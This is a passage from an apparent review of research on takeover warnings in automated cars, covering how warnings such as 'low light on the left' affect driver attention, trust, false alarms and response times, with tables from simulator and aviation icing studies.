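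For darkness, the scene might be "after sunset, with street lamps on one side only". A driver can check this at a glance, and engineers can measure how closely it matches the camera's real limit. Suppose they record 1,000 stretches of road after sunset and find that the left side is too dark for the detector in 100 of them. Lamps stand only on the right in 120 stretches, including 80 of those 100. A driver who takes over whenever lamps stand on one side only would do so in those 80 risky stretches, and needlessly in 40 others. If most of the 20 missed stretches had no lamps, "unlit road" could become a second scene.

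Drivers who learn such a rule may not act on it. In the same experiment by Itoh, the car sometimes failed to detect a traffic cone in the lane and made no request. Many drivers didn't respond properly, whichever form of instruction they had received, although nobody had told them when the system might miss an object. An experiment on darkness should therefore include a drive in which the request fails on a half-lit road. The fog experiments included no equivalent drive in fog. Before the drive, experimenters could show drivers unlabelled clips filmed at several light levels and ask in which of them the system could cope. The answers would show what threshold the drivers had learned, and engineers could compare it with the detector's.

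Some designs continuously show what the system detects, so the driver does not have to remember a threshold. In a simulator study with 18 drivers, *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results* (2021), displaying the camera's recognition results improved drivers' understanding of a Level 2 system. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested a similar display with 48 drivers, by day and by night, in a Level 2 car that failed without asking the driver to take over. Boxes on the windscreen marked the people and vehicles that the system had detected, so if a pedestrian had no box, the system had missed them. The boxes improved situation awareness more than the other displays tested. With this display, a driver at dusk would not need to know how dark is too dark for the system, but would have to be watching the road and see a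 pedestrian before noticing that the box was missing.

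## Showing where the problem lies and how serious it is

A "low light" warning tells the driver what is wrong with the camera image, but not where the image is dark or how much the darkness matters. "Low light on the left" adds the location, but the driver still can't tell whether the car would miss one pedestrian in a hundred or one in two. Researchers have mostly tested ways of showing location and severity separately. They have used signals from one side of the car and markings laid over the view of the road to show location, and reliability displays, which continuously show how far the driver can depend on the system, to show severity.

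### Signals from one side

A car can indicate a place without words by sounding a tone from that side. But a tone from the left could mean "danger on the left" or "go left", which call for opposite movements. Huang and Pitts (2022) compared the two meanings in *Takeover requests for automated driving*. In some drives, the signal came from the side the driver should steer towards, and in others it came from the side where the danger was. Participants knew which rule applied.

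The 24 participants, all students in their twenties, played a spot-the-difference game while a simulated Level 3 car drove in the middle of three lanes. When the vehicle ahead stopped for roadworks, the car requested a takeover with 4 or 7 seconds left. The driver then had to move into whichever neighbouring lane had more room. The request was a yellow circle on the road, a beep, a vibration at the waist or a combination of these.

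| Average result | Signal on the side to steer towards | Signal on the opposite side | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| First control input | 1.75 s | 1.79 s | 0.087 |
| Start of the lane change | 2.88 s | 2.93 s | 0.146 |
| Peak acceleration (lower is smoother) | 10.8 m/s² | 11.1 m/s² | 0.148 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the largest time saving amounts to only about a metre of travel at 80 km/h. The side made a larger difference for two of the seven signal types, 0.19 seconds for the yellow circle alone and 0.10 seconds for the beep with vibration. Huang and Pitts have no explanation for this pattern. The time budget had a clearer effect on how well people drove, since they handled the car more roughly with 4 seconds than with 7 (p = 0.007).

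92% of participants wanted the signal on the side they should steer towards, a much stronger preference than their driving suggests. So if the car at dusk marked the dark side with a beep from the left, many drivers might take the beep as an instruction to go left. The spoken phrase "low light on the left" avoids this by naming what is on the left.

Drivers who have enough time may still do well with a signal from the side of the danger. Huang and Pitts cite an experiment by Straughn and others on sounds that warned drivers of a pedestrian crossing the road. Drivers with little time responded faster when the sound came from the side they should steer towards, while those with more time responded faster when it came from the opposite side. However, these people were already driving, and the sound warned of an actual pedestrian.

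### Marking a hazard or recommending a manoeuvre

Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues (2019), in *Rolling Out the Red (and Green) Carpet*, tested whether marking the hazard itself helps. Xie and Yuan describe this experiment as the one with the highlighted obstacle. Twenty-five people played a game on a tablet while a simulated car drove at 110 km/h towards a much slower vehicle. The seat vibrated 12 seconds before the car would have collided with it. In half of the takeovers, the left lane was free long enough for the driver to change lanes. In the other half, a group of fast cars was too close, so the driver had to brake and wait.

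Each participant drove with no overlay and with three different ones, and met six takeovers with each.

| Overlay on the road | What it told the driver | Decisions, compared with no overlay | Rated usefulness (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond the vibration | – | 0.66 |
| Blue sphere | Where the slow vehicle was | Fewer correct lane changes, more needless braking | 0.33 |
| Green carpet or red barrier | Whether the left lane was free | More correct decisions | 1.08 |
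| Green or red arrow | Whether to change lanes or brake | More correct decisions | 1.16 |

No overlay made drivers start steering significantly sooner. The carpet and the arrow helped drivers with the decision that followed, and also led them to change lanes sooner when the lane was free. The sphere showed only a location. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that drivers may have braked because they didn't understand it or took it as a sign of danger.

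Like the sphere, "low light on the left" recommends no action, and it is vaguer because the sphere surrounded a vehicle that the driver could see. Braking was a mistake in the experiment because the next lane was free and following traffic could have hit the car. But on a road where someone may be standing in the dark, slowing down moderately is probably right, so the result is less discouraging for warnings about darkness than it looks.

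The overlays also affected where drivers turned their heads. About 70 metres after the request, drivers who had to brake turned their heads less if they had the arrow than if they had no overlay. Eriksson and colleagues call this a possible case of attentional tunnelling, in which people concentrate on a marked object and neglect everything else, including the mirrors. The arrow may also have made checking the left lane unnecessary, because it already showed drivers that they should not move into it.

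### A pedestrian on the left and one on the right

In visual search experiments, the psychologists Yeh and Wickens found that a cue helped people find targets faster where it pointed but could make them miss targets elsewhere. So for the car at dusk, the warning "on the left" should help the driver notice a pedestrian on the left but may make them miss one on the right.

Suppose a driver who looks up needs one second to check each side of the road. Without a cue, the driver is equally likely to start on either side and finds a pedestrian after 1.5 seconds on average. A driver who hears "left" finds a pedestrian on the left after 1 second and one on the right after 2. If pedestrians are equally likely to be on either side, the average is still 1.5 seconds. If four in five are on the left, it falls to 1.2 seconds, and a car at 80 km/h travels about 7 metres less before the driver finds the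 pedestrian. This assumes that the driver also checks the right, and the cueing experiments suggest that some drivers may not.

Darkness on the left makes the car more likely to miss pedestrians on that side, but it does not make pedestrians more likely to be there. While the car is driving, it can respond to people on the lit right side, so most of the pedestrians it would miss are on the left, and the driver should look there first. After the takeover, the driver is responsible for both sides, and a pedestrian under the lamps is in as much danger as one in the dark. The cue still correctly shows where the camera is unreliable, but it is then a poor guide to where the driver should look, unless the car keeps an emergency braking function that still works on the right.

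This suggests that warnings should give the location of a problem early. "Low light on the left" is a sensible way to ask drivers to watch that side while the car is still driving itself. In an urgent takeover request, it directs their attention to one side when they need to look at the whole road.

### When the driver cannot see either

The argument so far depends on the driver seeing something when they look left, and that varies with the light and the driver. A camera that has adjusted to bright lamps on the right may record the left as black while a person can still make out a figure there. If the roadside is darker, or the pedestrian wears dark clothes, the driver may see no more than the camera records. A driver who has just looked up from a bright screen may also see less for a while.

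Driessen (2019), in *Feeling Uncertain*, varied what the driver and the machine could see. Fourteen people drove a simulated car themselves, wearing a belt that vibrated on the side from which another vehicle was approaching. In two settings, fog at night cut the driver's view to 33 metres, or about one second of travel at the target speed of 120 km/h. The machine could always identify the other vehicle's lane in one of these settings, but in the other a tunnel prevented it from doing so beyond 33 metres. In the tunnel setting, the belt either did not vibrate until the vehicle was closer or swept its vibration back and forth across both lanes to show that a vehicle was coming but its lane was uncertain.

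| What the belt conveyed in fog | Average smallest time to collision with a slower vehicle ahead |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the vehicle was 33 m away | 1.24 s |
| An early signal covering both lanes | 2.59 s |
| An early signal for the exact lane | 3.90 s |

Both early signals made driving safer, and even the one that gave only a vague location was much better than no signal. When the vehicle came from behind, the vague signal also made drivers look more at their mirrors. In a third setting, with rain that affected the automated system but hardly affected the driver's view, this shift in gaze was not significant (p = 0.066). Drivers found the vague signal more useful when they couldn't see for themselves, rating its usefulness 1.37 in the fog and 0.16 in the rain on a scale from −2 to 2.

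The dusk warning cannot help in the same way, because the belt pointed to vehicles the machine had detected, not to an area where it might have missed someone. Looking into the dark area doesn't help if the driver can't see there either. One of Driessen's participants also said such a belt would probably tempt them to drive faster, which would be the wrong response on a dark road.

Poor visibility alone does not always make a takeover worse. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, Peng, Chen and Chen (2022) had 30 people watch videos in a simulated Level 3 car that followed another vehicle at 80 km/h. At the takeover request, the other vehicle either kept its speed or braked. Fog that limited visibility to 140 metres had no significant effect on how fast people took over, what they did first or how close they came to a collision. But the vehicle ahead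 was never more than about 89 metres away when the request came, so drivers could see it and its tail lamps through the fog. The result may not apply to hazards without lights, such as a pedestrian on an unlit roadside.

The same experiment does show the value of braking. Peng and colleagues counted a takeover as high risk if the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds. When the vehicle ahead braked, the odds of a high-risk takeover were 78% lower for drivers who braked first than for those who steered or accelerated first. The odds rose by 24% with each extra second between switching to manual driving and the first real control input. Drivers chose their own responses, so the figure for braking may partly reflect who chose to brake. Of the 360 takeovers in which the vehicle ahead braked, 12 ended in a collision.

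On a dark road, a driver has to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see. The next table assumes a driver who is already in control, reacts to a pedestrian within one second and brakes at 7 m/s² on a dry road.

| Distance at which the driver can see the pedestrian | Highest speed at which the driver can stop in time |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 40 km/h |
| 30 m | 53 km/h |
| 50 m | 73 km/h |
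| 80 m | 98 km/h |

At 80 km/h, this driver needs about 58 metres to stop. If they can make out a person on the left at 80 metres, "look left" is useful advice because they still have time to act on it. If they can see a person only at 30 metres, they could look left and still hit the pedestrian, and only a lower speed would prevent it. The car has no measure of how well its driver can see, so slowing down is the safer advice when the left side is very dark. Slowing down also protects a pedestrian on the right.

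### Displays of how reliable the system is

A reliability display can show that driving is getting gradually harder at dusk, which an on-or-off warning cannot. In an early example, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) showed drivers a simple face with a hand gesture whenever the automation was uncertain. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues report in *Automation Transparency* that the face lengthened drivers' time to collision but had only two states. A later display by Helldin and others used seven bars. Drivers who had the bars looked away from the road for longer than those who didn't, yet they took over control faster.

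Kunze and colleagues tied their display directly to visibility. A heartbeat on the dashboard quickened from 50 to 140 beats per minute as fog reduced visibility from about 1,000 metres to 91. Thirty-four people searched for shapes on a tablet during a 20-minute simulated drive, half-watching the road as the fog came and went. The drive ended in thick fog, where the car requested a takeover 7 seconds before it would have collided with a stopped vehicle.

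Drivers with the heartbeat had a minimum time to collision of 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.64 seconds for those without it, and they swerved less sharply. They did not start to respond significantly sooner; the benefit came from where they had looked before the request. As the fog thickened, they moved about 22% of their viewing time from the tablet, mostly to the road. Drivers without the heartbeat could see the same fog through the windscreen but didn't significantly change where they looked.

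This means that at dusk, drivers who are busy with something else may not respond to a condition in plain view. They need something to make them look up. The heartbeat did this, but drivers spent 12% of their viewing time on the display shortly before the request. They also reported more effort and solved fewer search tasks, even in clear weather.

A display at the edge of the driver's vision might avoid this drawback. Figalová, Chuang and colleagues, in *Ambient Light Conveying Reliability Improves Drivers' Takeover Performance without Increasing Mental Workload*, put a strip of coloured light around the windscreen. Forty-two people in two groups did a search task in a simulated Level 3 car and received ten takeover requests. For one group, the light turned from green to yellow 7 seconds before each request, to orange 4 seconds before and to red 1 second before. For the other group, it stayed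 green until they took over.

The light did not measurably increase mental workload, either in questionnaires or in electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity in the brain. The evidence for better driving is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Figalová and colleagues measured how jerkily people drove after each takeover request and found no overall difference between the groups (p = 0.897). The groups did change differently over time, and drivers without reliability information drove more jerkily towards the end. Many of the significant changes in that group involve the tenth and last takeover. The experiment also can't separate the effect of showing several reliability levels from the effect of giving 7 seconds' notice, because no group received a single early signal.

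The light also gave false alarms, changing colour and then returning to green. One can work out what each colour meant in practice from the number of these false alarms.

| Colour reached | Times it appeared | Times a takeover request followed |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 24 | 10 (42%) |
| Orange | 16 | 10 (63%) |
| Red | 12 | 10 (83%) |

Most drivers said they learned to ignore yellow and look up only at orange or red. This was sensible, since orange still gave them 4 seconds, but it reduced four levels to two. If a car distinguished four degrees of darkness, its driver might likewise use only two levels, "fine" and "look up now".

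Drivers may ignore a display if they are doing something entertaining enough. In the head-up display study by Gerber and colleagues, people watched short documentaries projected above the road for about 14 minutes. One group saw only the video. A second also saw coloured bars beside it that grew and turned red as the situation became more uncertain. A third saw the words "check environment" replace the video when uncertainty was high, and a fourth saw both the bars and the interruptions.

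People with only the video watched it for 473 seconds on average, and people who also had the bars watched it for 512, which is not a significant difference. Interruptions cut the average to 376 seconds, or 355 when combined with the bars. This was partly because there was no picture to watch during an interruption, but these groups also looked at the video less while it was playing. When a pedestrian near the end seemed about to step into the road without looking, the groups with interruptions watched the road more closely, and the group with both features reacted sooner than the group with interruptions alone. The other two groups mainly kept watching the video.

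The bars gave more information than "check environment", but the interruption changed what people did. The uncertainty in this study came from 18 experts' ratings of the recorded drive. Nobody had to take over during the drive, so the study shows where people look, not how well they would drive.

These displays do not establish what the level should measure. Kunze and colleagues displayed fog thickness, and a car at dusk could similarly display the brightness of the left side of the image. A level based on the competency score would track the detector's likely errors more closely, but it would also drop for reasons unrelated to light.

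### Whether a level needs a reason

If hearing that the car's reliability has fallen is enough to make drivers look up, they may not need to hear why. Chen, Chen and Bisantz (2023) tested this in *Adding visual contextual information to continuous sonification feedback about low-reliability situations*, using a simulated Level 3 car that continuously altered the background music as its reliability changed. The team had concluded in an earlier study, *Manipulating music to communicate automation reliability* (2021), that such a sound may help drivers keep track of the automation.

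In the new experiment, all 40 participants heard the sound. One group heard only the sound. A second also saw an explanation of what might be reducing the reliability, a third saw a recommended action to prepare for a takeover, and a fourth saw both. Each participant faced six low-reliability situations, including operational problems, system limits and unexpected events. Two of the six led to a takeover request.

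The added information changed how drivers took in visual information, which Chen and colleagues consider a benefit. It did not affect whether drivers took over or how fast they responded to a request. Drivers' decisions and where they directed their attention varied with whether there were cues to the problem outside the vehicle and whether a hazard was present.

This experiment is the most direct evidence on whether drivers need an explanation along with the reliability level, and it suggests that the level is mostly what gets them to take over. However, with 40 people in four groups, it could have missed a modest effect of the explanation. Because every group heard the sound, the experiment doesn't show what an explanation would do for drivers who had no other sign of falling reliability. An explanation could also help drivers notice a pedestrian by making them look at the right part of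 the road, even if it didn't change when they took the wheel.

Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025), in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, found that an alert about the car's uncertainty can itself help people understand why the car asks them to take over. (This is Lars Kunze, not the Alexander Kunze of the heartbeat study.) Sixty people took part online in simulated drives with varying traffic and distracting tasks. When the alert came before the takeover request, they also found the request's timing more appropriate and felt better prepared. Switching from the other task became slightly easier, though it remained hard when the task was very distracting.

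The early alert may have worked by giving people time to look up and find the cause for themselves. Participants in Wiehr and colleagues' study also wanted earlier notice more than an explanation. An online study cannot show whether people would have handled a car better.

At dusk, looking up may not be enough, because the driver can't tell from a dark roadside whether the camera is affected. A warning that gives a reliability level but no reason could then make the driver look up without helping them identify the problem. The reason would matter even more when the driver can't see the fault, for example when the camera image is noisy or overexposed but the road looks normal.

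None of these experiments told drivers the reliability level together with the visual condition and its location. To test this combination with the dusk example, three groups could drive the same half-lit road with the same falling reliability level. One group would receive only the level, the second would also hear "low light", and the third would also hear "low light on the left". A pedestrian would appear on the left in some drives and on the right in others. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether naming the location helps drivers notice pedestrians on the left, and whether it makes them miss more on the right.

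## Trust, false alarms and wrongly named causes

Drivers use each warning to judge how much they can rely on the car, so a warning also affects what they do for the rest of the journey. Researchers call trust calibrated when it matches what a system can do, so that people rely on it when it is reliable and not otherwise. On the half-lit road, a driver with calibrated trust would watch a film while both sides are lit and look up when the left side goes dark.

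Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See (2004) write in *Trust in Automation* that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. A driver may distrust the car but still rely on it because they want to keep watching an exciting film.

More trust can be a bad result, and even the right amount of trust on average can be dangerous. Suppose a car's detector works on 90 of 100 stretches of road after dark, and the driver watches the road on 10 of them. The driver's reliance is perfectly calibrated if those are the 10 stretches where the detector fails. But if the driver instead watches 10 well-lit stretches where the detector works, they rely on the car just as often, including on every stretch where it may miss a pedestrian.

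### Explanations that raise trust too far

Learning why a system makes mistakes can lead people to trust it too much. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students decided whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids and so gave up useful help. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this distrust and made students trust and rely on the aid more, even when it did not deserve the trust.

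Knowing a general reason for a car's errors does not help a driver predict when the next one will come. A driver who knows that darkness affects the camera can excuse every mistake the car makes at night, and may go on relying on the car. A warning such as "Low light on the left" is more useful because it describes the road the car is on now, so the driver can rely on the car less until the light improves. It is not known whether drivers would use the warning this way or as another excuse for the car's mistakes.

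Attributing a failure to darkness may also preserve drivers' trust in the car. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Luo and others in which an automated vehicle's own errors damaged trust more than errors with external causes, such as other drivers or road conditions. Drivers may therefore trust a car more if it reports low light than if it reports a weak camera, although both messages could describe the same failure.

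In driving simulators, drivers' trust tends to grow while the car drives without errors, dip after a malfunction and recover after a few more faultless manoeuvres. The dip can disappear if drivers learn beforehand that glare and reflections can interfere with the sensors, and practise for when that happens. Preventing the dip is good if the malfunction is rare and harmless. But if the car fails on every dark road, it would be sensible for drivers to trust it less, and training that kept their trust steady would leave them too confident.

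The timing of an explanation also affects trust. In *Look who's talking now*, Du, Haspiel and colleagues had 32 people ride in a simulated Level 4 car, which never needed them to take over. On one drive, the car explained its actions 7 seconds in advance, for example with "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On another, it explained them within a second after acting. On a third, it gave no explanation, and on a fourth, it asked permission before acting.

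People trusted the car most when the explanation came first (p = 0.013 compared with no explanation, and p = 0.018 compared with an explanation afterwards). Averaged over both timings, explanations did not raise trust significantly. Du and colleagues suggest that timing explains some of the conflicting results in earlier work, including the experiment by Körber and others, in which explanations after a takeover did not raise trust. However, the events differed between drives, which could account for some of the effect.

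The car in this experiment always behaved sensibly and gave true reasons, so trusting it would never have been a mistake. The result is good news for a manufacturer that wants people to accept its cars, but it does not show that an early explanation helps drivers recognise when the car is about to fail, which is the purpose of a low-light warning.

### When the named cause is wrong

The clearest evidence that naming the wrong cause can be worse than naming none comes from aviation. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) summarises an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder in which 27 commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Ice formed on the wing in eight approaches and on the tailplane in another eight. The two kinds of icing call for different and partly opposite responses.

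One group of pilots had no aid. Another had a status display, which gave the location of the ice, and the third had a command display, which recommended a response. The information was right 70% of the time. When it was right, both displays helped. When it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid. Bragg and colleagues illustrate this with the share of approaches that ended in a stall, in which the aircraft loses lift:

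| Information from the aid | Approaches with a stall |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Accurate | 18% |
| Inaccurate | 89% |

Wrong information increased stalls about five times as much as right information reduced them. If these rates held for all the approaches, pilots using an aid that was right 70% of the time would have stalled in about 39% of them, more than with no aid. The rates are rough because they combine the two displays and each group had only nine pilots.

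When the information was wrong, pilots made fewer errors with the status display than with the command display, presumably because they still had to choose the response themselves. Bragg and colleagues therefore favour a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would be very dangerous. They favour a command display for urgent problems such as a stall, where a quick response may be worth the risk of a wrong one.

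"Low light on the left" resembles the status display, and "take over" resembles the command display. But a needless takeover is usually much less dangerous than the wrong recovery from a stall, so the experiment is a stronger argument against commands such as "steer right" than against "take over". It also gives reason for caution about naming causes, because pilots who were told only where the ice was still did badly when that information was wrong.

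The pilots had little chance to check the aid by eye, and a driver at dusk cannot check the camera by eye either. Bragg and colleagues report a survey in which 93% of 386 airline pilots relied mainly on looking for ice, although pilots cannot always see every surface of the aircraft, especially the tail.

In cars, the nearest equivalent is an experiment on in-vehicle robots that announced events aloud. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, had 30 people drive a simulated Level 3 car that requested takeovers at events such as roadworks and fog. Half of them heard only accurate information from the robot, while the other half heard information that was wrong one time in three. On the first drive, the robot announced what was happening and immediately gave the reason, but on the second it gave the reason only if the driver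 asked.

Drivers with the inaccurate robot took 2.45 seconds to switch off the automation after the message ended, compared with 1.54 seconds for the other group (p = 0.037). At 80 km/h, a car travels about 20 metres in the extra time. Taylor and colleagues think these drivers were looking at the road for confirmation, but the experiment did not record where they looked. It also compared two groups of drivers rather than responses to true and false messages. Part of the delay may therefore come from general suspicion of the robot, which would slow drivers even when the message was correct.

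The inaccurate robot did not significantly lower trust on a questionnaire (p = 0.17). Taylor and colleagues also measured trust by how often drivers obeyed a takeover request. When the robot gave reasons unprompted, drivers obeyed about as often whether or not its information was accurate. When drivers had to ask for reasons, those with the inaccurate robot obeyed less often (p = 0.035). They conclude that the unprompted reasons led drivers to trust the robot too much.

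This conclusion is doubtful. The requests came at real events even when the details were wrong, so drivers were right to obey them, and a driver who refused because of one false detail would have had worse-calibrated trust. The evidence is also weak, since drivers refused only 9 of the experiment's 240 requests. In addition, the drive with unprompted reasons always came first, so drivers' growing experience of false information could explain why some refused on the second drive.

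Taylor and colleagues cite stronger support for the general worry from an experiment on recognising targets. People who received more information about how an automated assistant worked did best when the assistant was reliable and worst when it was not. Another study they cite, however, found that such information reduced the harm from low reliability.

### Errors that passengers can see

Wrong explanations can also make people think worse of good driving. Kaufman and colleagues showed 232 people online videos of an automated car that always drove correctly. Each person watched nine scenes in three versions that differed only in the explanation. They rated each video from 0 to 10 and chose whether they would rely on the car or take control.

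| Explanation while the car brakes for a pedestrian | Comfort relying on the car | Would rely on the car | Confidence in its driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | 4.6 | 37% | 5.2 |
| "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 3.5 | 24% | 3.7 |
| "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." | 2.7 | 16% | 2.8 |

The quoted messages come from one scene, but the figures are averages over all the scenes. A wrong reason alone lowered every rating, and adding a wrong action lowered them further. Confidence fell more when the wrong action would have caused an accident if the car had carried it out.

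Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower even though it had not changed, but the lower ratings may be reasonable. A car that announces a cyclist when a pedestrian is crossing may have misidentified the pedestrian, and may not brake as well next time. The passenger cannot tell whether the error is in the perception system or only in the part that writes the explanation.

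These errors were easy to notice, especially for people who had also seen the correct version of the same scene. But a driver who hears "low light on the left" beside a dark verge cannot tell that the real problem is a smear on the lens. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and others in which people without specialist knowledge mostly failed to catch wrong explanations and believed the system anyway. For visual conditions, the loss of confidence in these ratings may therefore be the lesser problem, because a driver who doesn't notice that the named cause is wrong will not trust the car any less and will act on the wrong information.

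### False and needless alarms

A false alarm occurs when the monitor reports a problem although the perception system is working properly. False alarms can be common. The fuzzy monitor built by Salvi and colleagues raised 14 for every 18 correct alarms. An alarm can also be correct but needless, for example when the camera cannot see the left side of the road but nobody is standing there.

Most correct warnings about darkness would be needless because nobody is in the dark area. Suppose a commuter receives 100 correct warnings over a winter, and a pedestrian is in the dark area on one of those occasions. The other 99 times, the driver takes over and finds the road empty. If the alert doesn't name the cause, the driver can't tell these warnings from false alarms and may start to respond more slowly. In an experiment by Figalová and colleagues, drivers learned to ignore a yellow light that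 led to a takeover request less than half the time.

Naming the cause could help a driver who hears "low light on the left" and sees an unlit verge to understand why the car gave the warning, even though nothing happened. But the same words would make a false alarm on that road just as believable. As the table shows, whether drivers can recognise a false alarm depends on whether they can see the named condition.

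| | Left side looks dark | Left side looks well lit |
|---|---|---|
| Camera images are unreliable | The driver believes a correct alarm | The driver may dismiss a correct alarm because its stated cause is wrong |
| Camera images are reliable | The driver believes a false alarm | The driver can recognise a false alarm |

Naming a cause helps drivers dismiss false alarms only when the cause is visibly wrong. Even then, dismissing the alarm is risky, because the camera's images may be poor for another reason, such as condensation inside the camera. If the warning blames darkness but the lamps on the left are lit, a driver who decides that the warning is false could leave the car in control when its images are too poor to rely on.

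A warning that names a visibly wrong cause may also do lasting damage to a driver's trust, because people mistrust an aid more when it fails at something they find easy. Drivers can easily see when a street is brightly lit, so a single warning about darkness there might make them doubt many later warnings.

A driver should respond to a takeover request whether or not the stated reason seems right, and use the reason only to decide where to look and how fast to drive. Taylor and colleagues told participants they could refuse a request, in which case the simulated car avoided the obstacle itself. A real Level 3 car that gets no response begins to stop, which may be more dangerous than an unnecessary takeover.

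Drivers are freer to ignore an early notice to just watch the road than a takeover request. Ignoring a false notice does no harm and saves effort. A cause that drivers can check is more useful in an early notice, provided that they don't carry the habit of ignoring notices over to takeover requests.

Researchers could test on a track whether naming a cause, correctly or not, changes how drivers respond to later warnings. TU Dresden (2022) describes a study by the university and the inspection company DEKRA in which 36 people drove through four staged situations. The car gave a takeover warning in the one situation that was not critical and no warning in the three that were. Researchers could repeat the false warning with and without the words "low light on the left", beside a dark verge and beside a lit one. They would learn most by measuring how quickly drivers respond to the next warning,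 when the danger is real.

### How often the cause has to be right

A simple calculation shows how accurate a named cause has to be before it helps drivers on average. Suppose a correct cause lets the driver detect a hazard g seconds sooner than a bare alert would, and a wrong cause delays detection by l seconds. If the cause is right with probability a, the average time saved is

a · g − (1 − a) · l

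This is positive when a is greater than l / (g + l).

Nobody has measured g or l for darkness, so these numbers are invented. Let g be 0.8 seconds and l be longer, at 1.2 seconds, because a driver who looks in the wrong place has to notice the mistake and start again. The break-even accuracy is then 1.2 / (0.8 + 1.2), or 60%.

| Share of named causes that are right | Average effect on detection | At 80 km/h |
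|---|---|---|
| 48% | 0.24 s later | 5 m lost |
| 60% | None | None |
| 80% | 0.40 s sooner | 9 m gained |
| 95% | 0.70 s sooner | 16 m gained |

In this formula, accuracy is the share of "low light" warnings that are correct, not the share of dark scenes that the car recognises.

The break-even point depends only on the ratio of l to g. It is 50% if a wrong cause loses as much as a right one gains. In the icing experiment, accurate information reduced stalls by 12 percentage points and inaccurate information increased them by 59. Using these figures in the formula instead of seconds gives a break-even accuracy of 83%, well above the 70% that the aid achieved. Without extra training, the language model that Pohland and Tomlin tested named the true cause in at most 37% of images, which is below both break-even points.

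However, a car does not have to name a cause in every alert. Suppose that in 600 of 1,000 alerts, the car has strong evidence for a cause and is right 90% of the time, while in the other 400 it is right only 40% of the time. If it names a cause in every alert, it is right 70% of the time and saves an average of 0.20 seconds per alert. If it names a cause only in the 600 and gives the other 400 without one, it saves an average of 0.36 seconds across all 1,000. The threshold is therefore most useful when the car applies it to each alert separately.

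The car could also show the driver how confident it is. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches with an aid for detecting ice. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability. The others saw its continually updated confidence and had significantly fewer stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. A driver with a few seconds to respond has less time to weigh such information, so it might be better for the car to name a cause only when its confidence is high enough.

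The formula treats every second as equally valuable, but a collision either happens or does not, and this could change the answer. If a driver would see a pedestrian with 1 second to spare after a bare alert, a correct cause adds 0.8 seconds that the driver does not need, while a wrong one takes away 1.2 seconds and causes a collision. Naming the cause can then only do harm, however accurate the warnings usually are. If the driver would instead see the pedestrian half a second too late, only a correct cause can prevent the collision, so naming it can only help. A manufacturer would need to know how often each case occurs and how severe the collisions are, which cannot be determined from an average delay.

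Some wrongly named causes also do more harm than others. If the warning says "low light" when the problem is thin fog, the driver will probably slow down and look harder, which is right for both conditions. But a driver who hears "left" when the camera has failed on the right will look away from the danger. Giving both errors the same l overstates the harm of the first and understates the harm of the second.

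The formula covers one warning at a time, although drivers learn from all of them. After several wrong causes, a driver may start ignoring the named cause, so that even a correct one saves less than 0.8 seconds. A driver who keeps believing the wrong causes may form a false idea of when the camera fails. Drivers can learn the car's real limits from correct causes, which may therefore be worth more than the time they save in any one takeover.

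## Choosing the words, the channel and the timing

When a car detects that the left side of its camera image is too dark, it must also get the attention of a driver who may be watching a film. Researchers have compared tones, speech, text, light and vibration as ways to alert drivers, mostly with alerts that gave no cause. Signals that make a driver look up quickly often convey little about what is wrong, so a warning that names a cause usually needs more than one channel.

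### Which signals drivers notice

Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2021), in *Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance*, reviewed 25 simulator experiments in which drivers could take their eyes off the road. Six of the experiments that compared channels gave these average times, in seconds:

| What drivers were doing | Timed until | Visual only | Sound only | Vibration only | Visual and sound |
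|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, phoning or watching a video | First control input | 2.29 | 1.54 | 1.47 | – |
| Playing a game on a tablet | Button press | 6.91 | 2.24 | 2.85 | 2.12 |
| Watching a video | Button press | 2.42 | 2.23 | 2.18 | 1.97 |
| Reading | Hands on the wheel | 6.19 | – | – | 2.29 |
| Playing a game on a tablet | First control input | – | 3.24 | – | 4.61 |
| Watching a video or reading | First control input | – | 4.32 | – | 4.88 |

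Drivers responded most slowly to purely visual alerts in every experiment that included them. In the first tablet experiment, they took 4.7 seconds longer to respond to a visual alert than to a sound, and a car at 80 km/h covers about 100 metres in that time. Sound and vibration worked about equally well.

Adding a visual element to the warning did not reliably help. In the last two experiments in the table, drivers took over significantly later when text or an icon accompanied the sound, probably because they stopped to read it. This delay is harmful only if the warning comes too late to allow for it.

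Drivers may also miss the visual part of a warning. *Human Factors Design Guidance For Driver-Vehicle Interfaces* (Campbell, Brown and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes track tests in which distracted drivers received a warning during a surprise braking event. They reported noticing the sound 99% of the time and the visual signal 17% to 50% of the time.

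Yang, Deng and colleagues, in *The Effects of Multi-modal Takeover Request on Distracted Drivers' Takeover Performance*, found that the easiest warning to understand was also hard to notice. They tested four combinations on 18 distracted drivers in a simulator:

| Speech combined with | Result |
|---|---|
| A symbol | Easiest to understand, but difficult to notice |
| Vibration | Alerted drivers fastest, but they disliked it |
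| Ambient light | Gave guidance, but was inconvenient when time was short |
| Vibration and light | Best overall |

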